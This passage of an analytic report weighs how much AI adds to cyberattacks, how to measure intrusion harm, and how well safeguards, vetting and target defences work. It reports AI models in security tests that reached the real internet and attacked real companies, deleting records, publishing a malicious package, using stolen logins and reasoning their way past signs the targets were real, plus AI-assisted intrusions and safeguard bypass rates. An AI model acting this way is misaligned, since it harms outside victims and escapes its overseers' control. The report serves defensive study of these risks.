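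A skilled human team with the same tools and no starting access could probably have broken into the same organisations. If Anthropic is right about the attacker, the group already had such people or could hire them, and the AI would mainly have saved labour, letting the same team attack more targets. For a group without skilled hackers, the AI might have made the attacks possible. Any estimate of the uplift therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's attribution, which outsiders can't check.

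### More than 600 firewalls

A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so an intruder who takes it over may gain a way into the network. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports that one person or a very small group entered more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in by trying commonly reused passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

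Trying passwords on a large scale is an old technique that ordinary software can carry out. A person who already had a working administrator password could have entered the same firewall without AI. A second authentication factor would probably have stopped most of these entries, whoever the attacker was. AI therefore seems to have helped little with gaining access in this case.

The comparison changes once it includes skill. Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's ability as low to medium, but found a collection of custom tools that would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. They concluded that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled group. This is an expert judgement, since nobody can observe what the same attacker would have done without AI. The judgement is plausible because the attacker couldn't fix failed attacks or adapt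 when a target differed from the AI's plan, which suggests that building the tools took more skill than the attacker had.

The AI helped more with some steps than others. The attacker took complete sets of network logins from several organisations and went after their backup servers, which attackers often do to prepare for ransomware. But most attempts at anything beyond the easiest automated routes failed, and the attacker usually moved on when a target was well protected. This resembles the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's trial, where chatbots helped novices begin more than they helped them finish. The case also qualifies CSIS's view that groups with moderate resources gain most, because a weak attacker gained a lot of reach even without the skill to check the AI's work.

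Dependence on fixed plans may already limit the attacker less. In RAND's retest a few months later, agents could finish challenges with almost no human help, and the Swiss agency reports that agents now switch methods when a defence responds.

### Thirteen minutes inside an internet provider

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of an attack on an unnamed internet provider. The intruder was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, and planted software for controlling three other servers within 13 minutes. Several tasks ran at the same time, and when one approach failed, the intruder quickly changed the login, tool or route.

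Microsoft describes the techniques as largely familiar. An expert who controlled the same first server could probably have reached the same records, given more time. But a security team with a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder would catch only about 2% of intrusions in the first 13 minutes. The timings may understate how long the attack took, because they exclude any preparation before the first recovered command.

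Microsoft linked the operation to AI because the servers communicated with an address that hosted an AI platform designed for authorised penetration tests. But Microsoft could not tell which actions the AI took, or how the operator and the AI divided the work. A person with prepared scripts might also move quickly and run tasks in parallel. The case is good evidence that attackers use such platforms against real companies, but it doesn't reliably show how much the AI contributed.

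### Intrusions that nobody intended

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models also entered real systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred during capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic had told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet.

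- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The package ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
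- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The misconfiguration gave the models an internet connection, which any outsider has, but not the victims' passwords or a position inside their networks. A threat model for one of the victims should therefore list the starting access as "none" and treat the weak passwords and open services as exposed to everybody. In a threat model for the company running the test, the connection is the most important prerequisite. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned.

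The models mostly used basic techniques, so a moderately skilled person with an internet connection could probably have done similar damage. A criminal with those skills might have attacked, but a professional hired to solve the exercise would have had reasons to stop. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized from the effort needed to publish the package that the exercise had become real. A fair comparison would require giving human testers the same misconfigured exercise and counting how many attacked a real system. The closest evidence is from the Shenzhen experiment, in which people with AI were much more likely to take or allow an out-of-scope action than people without it.

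In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos argued after the July disclosure that the lessons were the same as in the OpenAI case, which McKerchar had called more of a containment story than an attacker story. Anthropic at first took a similar view, considering the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). By September, it had changed its mind and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

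The revised diagnosis rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive and attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

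Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and gave it to several models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models had the same access, so the difference must come from the models themselves. This is evidence that poor containment wasn't the only cause of the real incidents, though isolation would still have prevented them. The rates may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after saying they thought the environment was simulated.

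Isolation also can't protect outsiders when a test requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The threat model for a deployed agent that needs the internet has to cover what the agent is inclined to do as well as what it can reach.

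### Attacks missing from the records

Anthropic could reconstruct its test incidents because it had transcripts of what the models did. Few investigators of a criminal attack have records this complete. Even with the transcripts, Anthropic missed the incident involving Opus 4.6 in its first search, which covered about 141,000 of them. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Two of the victims had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, and many victims of criminal attacks are presumably never notified.

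AI companies see only what happens on their own services. The attacker in the firewall campaign used at least two AI providers, and the operator in the Mexican breach used both Claude and ChatGPT, so no company could see all the AI assistance in either case. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers may be invisible to every AI company. Banned accounts are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many attackers use AI or which model they prefer.

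Careless attackers are also easier to study. Amazon learned so much about the firewall campaign because the attacker left AI-written plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker with the same tools might have left investigators only a list of strange logins. Published cases may therefore make attackers who use AI look less skilled than they are.

Victims also decide what becomes public. The Swiss organisations came forward voluntarily, and their names remain secret. Four of the five attacks they reported succeeded, but firms are much less likely to notice or report failed attempts, so the AI agents' overall success rate may be well below 80%. If the same agents had made 95 other attempts that failed unnoticed, their success rate would be 4%.

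Investigators often infer the use of AI from signs in the attacker's code, such as comments that merely repeat the name of a function. Those signs may disappear as models write better code. CSIS says AI can also remove the language and programming habits that help investigators identify an attacker. Google and Amazon relied on Russian text to describe attackers as Russian-speaking, and future attackers could use AI to translate or remove such text.

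The label "AI-assisted" may soon no longer distinguish some attackers from others. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers probably use AI in some capacity. If so, there is no current group without AI to use as a baseline, and analysts would have to compare the total number of intrusions, or the damage they cause, with figures from before AI was widespread and account for other changes since then.

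## Measuring the harm an intrusion does

The number of break-ins is a poor measure for comparing the damage from intrusions before and after AI became common. The firewall campaign of early 2026 reached more than 600 devices, but access to a device only gives an intruder the opportunity to do harm. The amount of harm depends on what the intruder can reach, who else relies on it, how quickly the victim recovers and what the intruder wants.

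A cryptocurrency exchange holds assets that a thief can take directly. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that hackers stole $6 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. A carmaker has less to steal, but many other firms depend on it. The criminals who attacked Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in August 2025 targeted only that company, as NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) notes, but losses spread to thousands of suppliers and dealers. Slow recovery made the losses worse. Almost a month after the attack, JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) described a phased restart, with the company still working through a backlog of payments to suppliers.

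The harm from an intrusion depends partly on the attacker's aim, since a spy may copy files and leave everything running, while a saboteur with the same access may wipe the machines. Harm can also be unintended. In Anthropic's test incidents, a model deleted real records while trying to solve an exercise.

### What each measure misses

Security teams usually describe the technical effect of an attack as a loss of confidentiality (someone read what they shouldn't have), integrity (someone changed it) or availability (the owner couldn't use it). Other measures deal with the consequences.

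| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | What happened to data and systems | How much they mattered to anyone |
| Money | Theft, ransoms, repairs, lost sales | Harm without a price, such as exposed medical records |
| Days of disruption | How long a service was down | How many people relied on it, and thefts that interrupt nothing |
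| People affected | How far the harm spread | How badly each person suffered |
| Physical injury | Deaths and injuries | Nearly all the harm from ordinary data theft and fraud, and injuries that nobody traces to the attack |

Physical injury is probably the hardest harm to measure. If a hospital loses access to its records for a week and a patient gets worse after treatment is delayed, doctors may never know whether prompt treatment would have helped.

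Money is the easiest measure to compare across attacks, but the total depends on whose losses the analyst includes and over what period. If an attack delays a car's production from September to November, the factory's September output falls, but its sales for the year may not.

Some harm also occurs without an intrusion. Satter reports that European governments took websites offline in October 2026 after researchers used AI to find old flaws in the programming language PHP. The public lost access to those sites, but a record of break-ins would not include the disruption.

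### Three baselines

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 shows how much damage people could do without modern AI. The attackers, whom the US and UK governments identified as Russian, hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian tax software, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*. It encrypted hard drives and spread to multinational companies. About 80% of the affected systems were Ukrainian, but the largest published company losses were elsewhere. The number of infected machines is therefore a poor guide to where the money was lost.

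The $10 billion total usually given for NotPetya is a White House estimate. Company figures are easier to trace. Maersk, the Danish shipping firm, put its cost at up to $300 million, which Fortune (2018) attributes to replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers. CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* reports that the drug company Merck at first told investors it had lost $135 million in sales and spent another $175 million. Later estimates put Merck's damage at about $870 million, nearly three times as much, so early figures can be far too low. Six of the largest known victims lost about $2.3 billion in total. Over three quarters of the White House total must therefore come from other victims or from costs that these six firms didn't count.

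The JLR estimate uses a more open method. It comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that independently assesses large cyber events in the UK, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*. The Centre's analysts use six cost measures, which include lost business, incident response, rebuilding IT systems and supply chain interruptions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. The analysts then estimate how many people the event affected and combine that number with the cost to place the event on a five-point scale.

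The Centre estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, and rated it Category 3. BusinessCloud reports that most of the loss was in manufacturing output. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* says production stopped for five weeks and full recovery was not expected until January 2026. The Centre published its figure in October 2025, so part of it was a forecast. Its range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion depended on how quickly JLR recovered, and Wells (2025) notes that the loss could be higher if the attack had also damaged operational technology, the computers that run machinery.

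Reports link the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose hacking collective. AI is not known to have contributed, but criminals were already using it by 2025, so the attack is a weaker baseline than one known to have been carried out without AI.

Big events like these are rare. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a UK government study, asked a representative sample of organisations about the previous 12 months. In that period, 43% of businesses, or about 612,000, had identified a breach or attack, the same share as a year earlier. The median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was £0. The cost was £200 or less in three quarters of cases and £4,000 or less in 95%.

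These costs are respondents' own estimates rather than audited valuations, according to the UK government's technical report on the survey. The survey also misses attacks that nobody noticed, and DSIT warns that its headline figures don't always fully reflect extreme costs. A parts supplier that lost orders because JLR's factories stopped had no breach of its own to report, so even a perfect survey of this kind would miss much of the harm from the JLR attack.

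The survey ran from August to December 2025, before the models that completed AISI's company network. Some interviewees thought phishing had become easier for attackers, but the share of businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%. Any help AI was giving attackers by then had not produced a visible rise in these figures. The survey is therefore a useful starting point for measuring changes in 2026, though it is not a baseline for attacks without AI.

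### Why the average year is misleading

The survey and the JLR estimate together show how unevenly losses are distributed. If the bottom three quarters of the 612,000 affected businesses lost £200 each and the next 20% lost £4,000 each, the most the survey's figures allow, the worst incidents at these 95% of businesses would have cost about £580 million in total. That is less than a third of the estimated loss from the JLR attack. The comparison is rough, because businesses may have had several incidents and the Centre counts costs that the survey leaves out, but the gap is large.

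When a few events cause most of the loss, the average describes neither a typical victim nor a typical year. Suppose a country loses £100 million to ordinary attacks every year and has a 10% annual chance of a disaster that adds £2 billion. It loses £100 million in most years and £2.1 billion in a disaster year. Its average annual loss is £300 million, although it never loses that amount in any single year.

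If AI doubled the chance of a disaster to 20%, the average would rise to £500 million. The country would still have a 51% chance of getting through the next three years without a disaster, compared with 73% before. Either three years without a disaster or a single disaster would therefore be only weak evidence of whether AI had made a difference.

Extreme losses were also growing before AI agents were in wide use. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that they had increased fourfold since 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024). Attributing the whole increase between 2020 and 2026 to AI would therefore count this earlier trend as an effect of AI.

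### How AI could make a successful attack worse

AI can increase the damage from each successful attack as well as the chance of success, for example by helping attackers hit many victims at once. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in an IMF note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, that the main danger to the financial system is the scale of attacks more than new kinds of attack. Banks share cloud services, operating systems and open-source software, so an AI that finds a flaw in one common component may expose many banks in a short period.

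Shared weaknesses can make the worst case much worse without changing the average. If 100 banks each have an independent 1% chance of a serious breach this year, the expected number of breaches is one, and more than five is very unlikely. If all 100 depend on a single component with a 1% chance of failing, the expected number is still one, but the possible outcomes are none or 100. The NotPetya attackers exploited a shared dependency without AI. AI would make such dependencies quicker and cheaper to find.

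Simultaneous attacks can also increase the harm to each victim, because victims compete for the same help. Satter describes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which reported sharp increases in breaches in October 2026. Many put the increase at between 30% and 100%, compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. One response firm, Sygnia, turned away as many victims in one day as it had from January to June. The survey covers few firms, and Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that not all security companies agree with this account. But if victims have to wait for specialists, their systems will probably stay down longer. The number of attacks and the damage from each would then rise together, although the four-factor risk formula multiplies them as separate quantities.

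AI could also let attackers move on to better-defended targets, which often have more to lose. Suppose a gang attacks 100 small firms, succeeds in 10% of attempts and causes £100,000 of damage each time, for a total of £1 million. With AI, it attacks 100 large firms instead, succeeds in only 2% of attempts and causes £5 million of damage each time. The total damage rises tenfold to £10 million, even though the success rate falls by four fifths. SaferAI found only mixed evidence for such a shift in its models, but these used estimates of 2025 AI, which had not yet taken over a hardened test network.

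The harm also depends on how fast an attack spreads after the break-in. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, 65% less than a year earlier. If ransomware spreads to 10 machines an hour and the security team stops it after four hours, the firm has to restore 40 machines. At 100 machines an hour, it has to restore 400. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, told Artemis that AI sometimes lets attackers do damage before anyone can detect and contain them. He therefore thinks a firm's ability to recover may come to affect the cost of an interruption more than its preventive controls do.

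### Estimates from insurers and central banks

The 2026 estimates mostly concern cyber risk as a whole. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) estimates how likely insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, is to rise above plan. It gives a 25% chance of a 10-point rise, a 10% chance of a 20-point rise and a few percent chance of a 30-point rise. The company reviewed these figures because of Anthropic's Mythos model, but they cover changes in the frequency and severity of losses from any cause. In 2019, before today's AI, US insurers' loss ratios rose by an average of 30 points, which CyberCube links to a serious Windows flaw and the spread of rented ransomware.

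According to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), the research firm GlobalData expects cyber insurance premiums to total $16.6 billion worldwide in 2026. If CyberCube's model held for the whole market, a 10-point rise would add about $1.7 billion in claims. That figure excludes uninsured losses, and only 47% of UK businesses told DSIT they had any cyber insurance.

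Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an extreme event, a hypothetical attack on a major payment system. They estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three levels of severity, the lowest of which would cost $2.2 trillion. These are losses if the attack happens, so an analyst would still have to estimate how much AI changes its likelihood. The insurer Swiss Re says that extreme accumulated cyber losses exceed what private companies can bear (Hinton, 2026).

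Financial authorities have focused on how the risk is changing. ESRB (2026), the EU's watchdog for systemic financial risk, expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term and defences to improve in the long term. A November study from the European Central Bank predicts that attacks will become cheaper and faster while protection becomes more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, told banks and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. These warnings can help planners choose scenarios, but they don't include estimates of the losses.

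### How much of a loss to attribute to AI

Suppose an attacker used AI in an attack that cost £10 million. Counting all of it as AI's contribution assumes that without AI there would have been no loss. A better estimate subtracts the loss that would have been expected anyway:

AI's contribution = actual loss − (chance the attack would have succeeded without AI × loss it would then have caused)

| Attacker | Chance of success without AI | Loss without AI | AI's contribution |
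|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with an administrator password | 100% | £10 million | £0 |
| Skilled gang, slower without AI | 60% | £8 million | £5.2 million |
| Novice who couldn't have done it alone | 0% | – | £10 million |

The full loss is the right measure of harm only when the attacker is a novice. Even then, it may overstate the harm to society as a whole if the novice would otherwise have spent the time on a simpler fraud against someone else.

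Experiments can suggest how often successful attacks depend on AI. If a fraction p₀ of attackers succeed without AI and p₁ with it, and AI doesn't cause anyone to fail, then 1 − p₀/p₁ of the successes with AI depended on it. In the Shenzhen experiment, 15% of testers reached the internal networks without AI and 65% with it. If those rates are accurate, about 77% of the AI group's successes at that step depended on the AI.

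The same subtraction works for totals. The insurance broker Marsh told Reuters that its clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, attributed "a significant number" of them to AI. If May were a fair baseline and nothing else had changed, AI would account for the 57 additional incidents, or 54% of the October total, even if attackers had used it in all 105. But attackers were already using AI in May, which makes that baseline too high, and Schnur also blames organisations for taking longer to contain attacks. Marsh's figures are counts of incidents, so they don't show what share of the losses the additional incidents caused.

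Insurance claims may not show whether an attack involved AI. In *You can't really separate them* (Snape, 2026), the head of the cyber practice at the insurer HSB argues for keeping AI-powered attacks within ordinary cyber cover. This spares victims from having to prove how the attacker worked, but it gives insurers less reason to find out whether AI was used.

An attack usually has several causes, and their contributions can add up to more than the loss. If a novice could break into a firm only with an AI's help and only because the firm had no second login check, taking away the AI or adding the check would have prevented the whole £10 million loss. The AI and the missing check therefore each contributed £10 million.

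## Measuring how well countermeasures work

The effectiveness of a countermeasure is the harm it prevents after attackers have adapted to it. Removing one cause of an attack prevents the loss only if the attacker has no other way to succeed. An attacker who loses access to one AI model may download another, and an attacker who faces a second login check may target a firm that doesn't use one.

AI developers more often report the share of harmful requests a model refuses, which they can measure before any attack happens. A refusal prevents harm only if the attacker gives up, loses valuable time or has to settle for worse help. In RAND's trial, the chatbots refused at least one request from half of their users, and some of those users made progress anyway.

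### Where a countermeasure can act

The Frontier Model Forum groups countermeasures by whether they change the model, the system around it or conditions in wider society. This grouping covers only measures that AI developers can take or support, so the last row of the table adds defences at the target.

| Level | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training the model to refuse harmful requests, or to give a safe answer when a request could come from an attacker or a defender | The model keeps the underlying ability, and further training can undo the refusals |
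| System | Automatic screening of requests and answers, monitoring and banning of accounts, limits on who can use the model | Attackers and defenders often ask for the same things |
| Society | Sharing information about misuse, finding flaws in widely used software, giving vetted defenders stronger tools | Legal and commercial limits on sharing, and smaller organisations may miss out |
| Target | Installing updates, strong authentication, separating parts of the network, backups, monitoring | Every organisation has to do the work itself |

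Removing a dangerous ability from a model would be more thorough than training the model not to use it. The Forum describes removal methods, such as making a model forget selected skills, as largely experimental. Removal would also take the ability away from defenders, who need it to find and fix flaws.

The same overlap between attack and defence complicates automatic screening. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to a model is malicious, and a classifier (a program that sorts requests into acceptable and suspicious) catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones. Its *recall*, the share of malicious requests it catches, is 90%, but its *precision*, the share of flagged requests that are malicious, is only about 8%. A developer can easily raise recall by flagging more requests, so a recall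 figure means little without the precision.

### Tests of developers' safeguards

Developers can test safeguards separately, but testing them together matters because different safeguards may fail on the same requests. For example, if a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a classifier tested separately also catches 90%, only 1% get past both when their failures are independent. The share could be close to 10% if the classifier tends to miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

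OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports test results for the safeguards on Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for cyber capability. On OpenAI's own set of requests designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra therefore did not refuse 8.5% of the requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

How much protection that gives depends on what the attacker needs. If refusals are independent, a person who needs only one answer and can make ten attempts has a 59% chance of getting it, while a person who needs ten different answers and has one attempt at each has practically no chance of getting them all. Monitoring accounts helps against the first kind of attacker, because a developer that notices repeated suspicious requests can ban the user before the tenth attempt. OpenAI says that it applies stricter refusals to accounts it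 considers risky and has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. These measures may stop some requests that Astra itself wouldn't refuse, so the 91.5% could understate the protection.

The test could also overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI chose the requests and real attackers will look for methods that the company hasn't thought of. OpenAI's testers had already found general bypasses of its earlier safeguards, which it then strengthened. The Forum accepts that a developer's own staff may have blind spots and sees advantages in bringing in outside specialists. It also expects safeguard tests to stay useful for longer than capability tests, which become too easy as models improve. Even if the tests stay useful, their scores can go out of date because, as the Forum also warns, safeguards can become less effective as attackers learn.

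OpenAI also tested whether its models would cause harm when no user wanted them to. It gave them very hard or impossible hacking exercises and planted tempting targets in the security systems around the exercise. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though it doesn't show that Astra's true rate is zero.

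A safeguard protects only the systems where it is switched on. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. Testers often have good reason to switch safeguards off, as AISI did to measure what the Astra models could do in the Zero Energy range. But they then need another barrier between the model and the outside world.

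### Restricted access for vetted defenders

A developer that can't reliably tell attackers from defenders by their requests can try checking users' identities. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* (2026), Anthropic similarly let software makers use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their products while the public had no access.

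These programmes give defenders a head start, and the benefit depends on how many flaws are fixed, and how many of the fixes are installed, before attackers get a comparable model. If software makers fix 80% of the flaws that a new model can find, and their customers install 75% of the fixes in that time, the programme removes 60% of the exposure. A programme that finds many more flaws will achieve little if customers are slow to install the updates. This is why the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly discovered flaws.

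The Frontier Model Forum notes several problems with vetting: applicants can fake credentials, people change jobs, legitimate organisations can employ dishonest staff, and checking everyone by hand is slow. Vetted defenders' accounts are also worth stealing, because they give access to a model with fewer restrictions. Stricter vetting reduces these risks but excludes more small organisations. The accounting firm with 30 staff would probably never qualify, though it would still benefit if the makers of its software did.

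### How open-weight models limit safeguards

Safeguards and vetting work only while the attacker depends on the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor them, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often reverse the model's refusal training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a SaferAI test.

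Attackers who switch to an open-weight model currently get one that is several months behind the best closed models. AISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On narrow hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best models from four months before. On simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer estimate weaker evidence because it comes from few networks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

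The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026. Its estimate for cyber capability, published in October 2026, was six to seven months, which overlaps with the other organisation's estimate.

Switching may also save attackers money. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Anthropic models that AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it against 70 targets for the cost of one run with the closed models.

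AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April. NCSC now expects open-weight models to become comparable to the Astra models during 2027. Adding four to seven months to GPT-6.2 Astra's November 2026 release gives March to June 2027, which is consistent with that forecast.

Some officials think even this allows too much time. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate considers it "no longer safe" to assume that attackers will be many months behind. It notes that researchers have used cheap open-weight models to find many of the flaws first discovered with Mythos. This is worrying but doesn't show that the gap has closed, since a flaw is usually easier to find once someone has shown that it exists.

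Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from attackers. That is probably right in the long run, but "moot" is too strong for a measure that delays attackers by several months, because software makers can fix many flaws in that time.

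### An illustrative calculation of the remaining harm

The figures in this example are invented. Without AI, attackers would cause 100 units of harm a year. An AI model with no safeguards would raise this to 200. The developer adds safeguards that stop 90% of misuse, but 40% of attackers can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. The safeguards therefore protect only against the other 60% of attackers:

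share of the extra harm prevented = 90% × 60% = 54%

The extra harm falls from 100 to 46, which leaves a total of 146. Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most.

| Assumption | Extra harm left | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 46 | 146 |
| Safeguards stop 99% of misuse instead of 90% | 41 | 141 |
| 20% of attackers can switch instead of 40% | 28 | 128 |
| The 40% who can switch cause 80% of the extra harm | 82 | 182 |
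| Every attacker can switch | 100 | 200 |

Nearly perfect safeguards would prevent only 5 more units of harm, because most of the remaining harm comes from people who no longer use the model. Halving the number of attackers who can switch would prevent 18. The fourth row may be the most realistic, because an organised gang is more likely than a novice to have someone who can set up an open-weight model, and it can probably do more damage with one. In that case, a developer could truthfully report that its safeguards stop 90% of the misuse of its model, even though they prevent only 18% of the harm that AI adds.

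The number of attackers who can switch also changes over time. If nobody can switch until a comparable open-weight model appears after six months, and everyone can from then on, the safeguards prevent 90% of the extra harm for half a year, or 45 of the year's 100 extra units. The safeguards would prevent more harm if that model took longer to appear.

Defences at the target also reduce the original 100 units of harm, because they stop attackers who don't use AI. If every organisation adopted a defence that halved its losses, total harm would fall from 200 to 100 without any safeguards on the model, or from 146 to 73 with them. The difficulty is adoption, because if only half of organisations had the defence and attackers turned to the others, the total might hardly fall. A safeguard on a popular model, in contrast, starts protecting every potential victim at once.

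### Defences at the target

In December 2026, NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with advice that mostly concerns access. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists three priorities:

1. Reduce what is exposed to the internet. Disconnect anything that doesn't need a connection, put many of the remaining systems behind identity checks or a private network, and install updates "within hours (rather than days)".
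2. Take old systems offline if nobody can scan, update or monitor them. Until then, assume that someone may already have broken into them.
3. Strengthen everything else. Use passkeys (a form of login with no password to steal) where possible and a second login check elsewhere, keep tested backups, and rehearse the response to an attack.

NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new. It would have been good advice against human attackers ten years ago, and the title of NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on attacks with AI agents, fits that view. But organisations can no longer safely put it off for as long. NCSC says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date, and that an organisation may have to reconsider risks it once accepted.

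The NCSC also says that the Zero Energy results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It thinks the latest models could possibly, or even probably, compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet the NCSC's basic standards. It expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

NCSC New Zealand tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, because AI shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. Faster updates also can't protect a system that has no update available. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* quotes NCSC's Chichester as saying that every organisation has systems it can't patch, so the design of the network will matter more. For example, if a network is divided into separate parts, an intruder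 who takes over an unpatched machine still has to get from there to the valuable files.

In earlier tests, separation held back most of the unaided testers in the Shenzhen experiment, but it didn't stop the Astra models in the Zero Energy range, where the models started with a foothold. Separation therefore seems to slow or stop many attackers, but not to reliably stop the best models.

Chichester recommends rehearsal above any other single step. This advice and NCSC's list are based on experience. To measure how much each step reduces losses, researchers would have to compare similar organisations that did and didn't take it.

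### AI-assisted defence

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes using these models to strengthen systems before an attack, detect and investigate attacks, and automate the response.

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a month in which teams from nine UK government organisations used AI to search their public code for weaknesses. They recorded 407 findings, some of them critical. The AI cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time spent checking the results. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

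The count of 407 is a poor measure of how much harm the project prevented. It includes weaknesses that the organisations already knew about and had dealt with in other ways, and nobody knows which of the others an attacker would have found. But because the code was public, an attacker could have run the same search with the same access and probably at a similar cost. Unlike an attacker, the government could repair the code. It also knew what other protections were in place, which helped the teams discard false alarms. One team had successive AI agents challenge each finding before a person checked it, and an agent downgraded one finding after establishing that a backup mechanism existed.

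In the case study, the teams found that people could not check results nearly as fast as the AI produced them. Repairs also had to go through the usual process.

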